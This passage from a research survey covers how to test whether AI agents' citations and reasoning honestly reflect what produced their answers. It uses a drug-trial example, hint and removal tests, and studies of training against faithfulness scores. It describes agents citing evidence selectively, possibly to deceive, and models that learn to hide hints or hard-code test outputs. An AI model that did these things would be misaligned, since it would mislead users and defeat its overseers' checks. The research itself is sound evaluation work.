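Suppose ten trials have tested a drug. Four found that it worked (score 1) and six found no effect (score 0), so the average score is 0.4. A research agent reads all ten reports, answers that the drug works, and cites three favourable trials that it actually used.

The answer passes a support check because all three trials found a benefit. It also passes a removal test if, for example, its probability is 0.90 with all ten reports and 0.35 without the three cited ones. Removing one trial at a time might change the probability little, since the other favourable trials report the same finding. The answer fails the pool comparison because the cited trials average 1.0 and the pool averages 0.4.

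Chance is an unlikely explanation. Three trials drawn at random would all be favourable with probability

4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8 = 1/30,

or about 3%. If the agent had cited only one trial, the probability would have been 40%, so an auditor would have needed to repeat the test on many answers. The result also depends on how the auditor weights the trials. If each favourable trial had 1,000 patients and each of the others had 100, the average weighted by patients would be 4,000/4,600, or 0.87, and most of the gap would disappear.

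A second agent has the same ten reports but answers from memory that trials of the drug disagree. It then attaches five trials, two favourable and three that found no effect. The answer passes a support check, because the five trials do disagree, and the pool comparison, because the five average 0.4. It fails a removal test if the answer's probability is 0.90 with the ten reports and 0.89 without them. A more direct test would be to rewrite all ten reports so that they found a benefit. If the agent still answered that trials disagree, it probably wasn't relying on the reports. A planting test might also catch the agent, but only if the agent had chosen its citations by wording.

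A patient would learn more about the drug from the second answer, even though its citations misstate where the answer came from. A developer who hoped to fix the agent by correcting its sources would need to know about the misstatement, because new reports would not change the answer.

Pool comparisons can also show where an agent lost evidence. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) compares an agent's citations with a list of sources that it should have cited, and separates what the search missed from what the agent left out. If the search had found six of the ten trials and the agent had cited three of those six, the share cited would be

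6/10 × 3/6 = 3/10.

This share ignores direction, however. Three favourable trials would score the same as a mixture.

### Using a test on another form of evidence

Researchers have tried removal tests on every form of shown evidence. Other tests are harder to adapt from one form to another, and some of the designs below are only proposals.

Angdembay and colleagues tried a support check on reasoning, in which a program judged whether each step followed from the question and the earlier steps. The number of unsupported steps scored 0.57 at identifying unfaithful reasoning, but that score mostly reflected the length of the reasoning. The share of unsupported steps did no better than chance. Reasoning can therefore be well supported at each step and still misreport how the model reached its answer.

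Abbas and colleagues ran something close to a hint test for citations. Their false numbers worked as cues, and they checked whether answers that followed a cue cited a passage containing it. For the four larger models, between 86% and more than 99% of the cited answers did. But they had changed the number in every passage where it appeared, so the test couldn't show which passage the model had used. Changing one passage at a time would make the test stricter. Another proposed test would put the cue outside the sources, for example by adding that the user's doctor believes in the drug. If the answer changed, the tester would check whether it mentioned the doctor or cited only trials.

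A planting test for neighbours is also a proposal. If a new photograph of a skin lesion has a ruler along its edge, the tester could add a similar ruler to an unrelated stored photograph and see whether the program then shows that photograph as a similar case. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash did something similar in their digit experiment, but they altered the new image rather than the stored ones. The test suits programs that look up neighbours after computing the output. If the neighbours help determine the output, the added ruler could change the calculation itself, in which case showing the altered photograph would be faithful.

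A pool comparison for reasoning steps needs a list of what the model could have considered. Giannouris and colleagues had such a list for summaries because they supplied the six facts themselves. A tester could try the same approach for reasoning, though this too is a proposal. The tester would put the ten trial reports in the prompt and compare the trials the reasoning discusses with all ten. This comparison would miss considerations the model learned in training. The tester would also need to record how the reasoning treats each trial, because a model can mention contrary evidence and dismiss it for a bad reason.

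### Evidence of intent

The agent may have given the first drug answer because the search ranked the favourable trials first, because training rewarded confident answers, or because it chose trials that would persuade the reader. The pool comparison gives 1.0 against 0.4 whatever the cause. A removal test can show that the cited trials influenced the answer, but not why the agent left out the others. A hint test can't show why something was omitted either, because a model can leave an influence out of its reasoning without aiming to mislead.

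Shi and colleagues describe four ways to look for strategic deception:

- compare the model's behaviour under different incentives to mislead
- read its reasoning for plans to mislead
- check whether its later actions match its stated intentions
- look for a gap between what it represents internally as true and what it writes

Methods for finding such a gap are still imperfect. A single output can also be partly strategic and partly a side effect of training, for example when a weak goal reinforces a habit.

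A tester would vary the incentive in the drug example by changing only the agent's client and keeping the question, the ten reports and their ranking the same. Suppose the cited trials average 0.4 when the client is a public health agency, 0.9 when it is the drug's maker and 0.1 when it is a competitor. The ranking was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference, and the agent's choice of evidence must depend on the client. If the average were 0.9 for all three clients, the ranking or the agent's training would be a more likely cause.

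Even a clear response to the incentive doesn't prove intent, because the agent may only be imitating what drug companies publish. The tester could add a condition in which the agent knows that the reader already has all ten reports, so leaving some out is less likely to mislead. If the agent cited a fair sample only in that condition, its selection would seem to depend on what the reader knows. Making the same selection for every client wouldn't rule out intent either, since the agent might be pursuing an objective of its own.

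Giannouris and colleagues ran an experiment of this general kind, comparing neutral summaries with summaries for an institution. But the models were told to write on the institution's behalf, so the changes in order and wording may come from following instructions rather than from an objective of the models' own.

### Whether the measures agree

Most comparisons of faithfulness measures concern written reasoning. Measures agree well when they score the same alteration in different ways. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three ways of scoring how much an alteration changed the answer correlated with one another at 0.67 or higher.

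Measures that alter different things agree much less. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests whether internal features shared by the reasoning and the answer drive the answer. In a small comparison on one model, the test's scores correlated at about 0.10 with measures that alter the text and at 0.25 with a measure based on unlearning, which trains the model to forget the content of a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.

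Zaman and Srivastava applied the unlearning test to reasoning that had failed a hint test. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the reasoning they could test passed. The test is lenient, however, because forgetting any one step is enough. If forgetting a step had a 7% chance of changing the answer through side effects alone, reasoning with ten steps would pass with probability

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%.

Some disagreement comes from how researchers score a single test. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined why scoring methods gave different disclosure rates for the same 10,276 hint cases. The gap was largest when the hint was a professor's opinion. A keyword search backed by three language models found disclosure in 97.3% of these cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 53.9%. The keyword search counted any mention of the hint, whereas Claude had to judge whether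 the hint was a reason for the answer. In 883 cases only the first method found disclosure, and in two cases only Claude did. The two methods also ranked the 12 models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other.

Agreement between the measures would not prove them right. Angdembay and colleagues found a signal that correlated at 0.87 with the step-removal score but predicted the human labels no better than chance. Those labels are also uncertain. A rule that treats all reasoning behind wrong answers as unfaithful scored 0.70 against them, at least as well as any calculated measure. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which introduced the labels, had reported only a weak link between correctness and faithfulness. The labels changed between versions, and the share of unfaithful reasoning that accompanied wrong answers rose from 52% to 69%.

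Another approach, which Zaman and Srivastava used in an earlier study, is to edit a model so that researchers know which of two pieces of reasoning is more faithful. According to *CASE* (2026), cutting the reasoning short and replacing it with dots were among the most reliable measures in that study. But Angdembay and colleagues cite the same study as finding that prominent measures often failed to beat random baselines.

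### Training against a measure

If developers reward a model for a high faithfulness score, it may become more faithful or only learn to raise the score. Developers can find out which by checking measures not used in training. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three small models in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several pieces of reasoning for each question, scored them with one measure, and trained the model either to imitate the best or to prefer the best to the worst.

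Four of the measures alter the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with dots or paraphrasing it. Training on one of these improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If training had no effect, about half would improve by chance. Training on an unlearning measure improved the text-based measures more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons. Some measures conflicted. Training models to respond to inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in eight of 12 cases, perhaps because a model scores well on the first measure by changing its answer and on the second by keeping it.

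Yu and colleagues used such measures as rewards in reinforcement learning, with worse results. Before training, when a hint changed Gemma-3-4B's answer, the model disclosed the hint 20.2% of the time. Rewarding only correct answers lowered this rate to 18.8%, and adding a reward for answers that changed when the reasoning was cut short lowered it to 4.8%. The model learned to write reasoning that was easy to disrupt, averaging 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 after training on correctness alone. Only 27% of this shorter reasoning explicitly derived the answer. Rewarding the model for changing its answer when mistakes were inserted into its reasoning made it correct itself less often, because correcting a mistake preserves the answer and lowers the reward.

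The two studies' results may differ because Sun and colleagues trained on a fixed set of samples and saw little change in length. In reinforcement learning, a model keeps producing new reasoning and has more chances to find a way to raise its score. Sun and colleagues also left out the hint test, so their results don't show whether disclosure improved.

Yu and colleagues' own reward, based on shuffling the steps, raised disclosure to 34.0%. But the model's score for sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, also rose, from 0.106 before training to 0.218. If that score is the share of answers that followed a hint, and both figures describe similar questions, the share that followed a hint without disclosing it rose from about

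0.106 × (1 − 0.202) ≈ 8.5% to 0.218 × (1 − 0.340) ≈ 14.4%.

The model would then have become more open about hints while also hiding more of them in total.

Jia and colleagues changed how the model learned from the reward, but not the reward itself. In their most successful method, only the reasoning text directly affected the updates to the model's parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as an ordinarily trained model, but its reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of those cases. With ordinary training, this rate fell during training. The 90% includes implicit mentions, which may require only that the hinted number appear in the reasoning. Invented arithmetic that ends in that number could therefore count. Explicit acknowledgements also held steady instead of declining.

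The reward did not include disclosure or any other faithfulness measure, so this is better evidence of a real change than a rise in a score the model had trained on. When Jia and colleagues rewarded models for code repairs that passed a set of visible tests, the models learned to hard-code the expected outputs instead of fixing the code. Models trained with the new method still cheated, but their reasoning showed it much more often.
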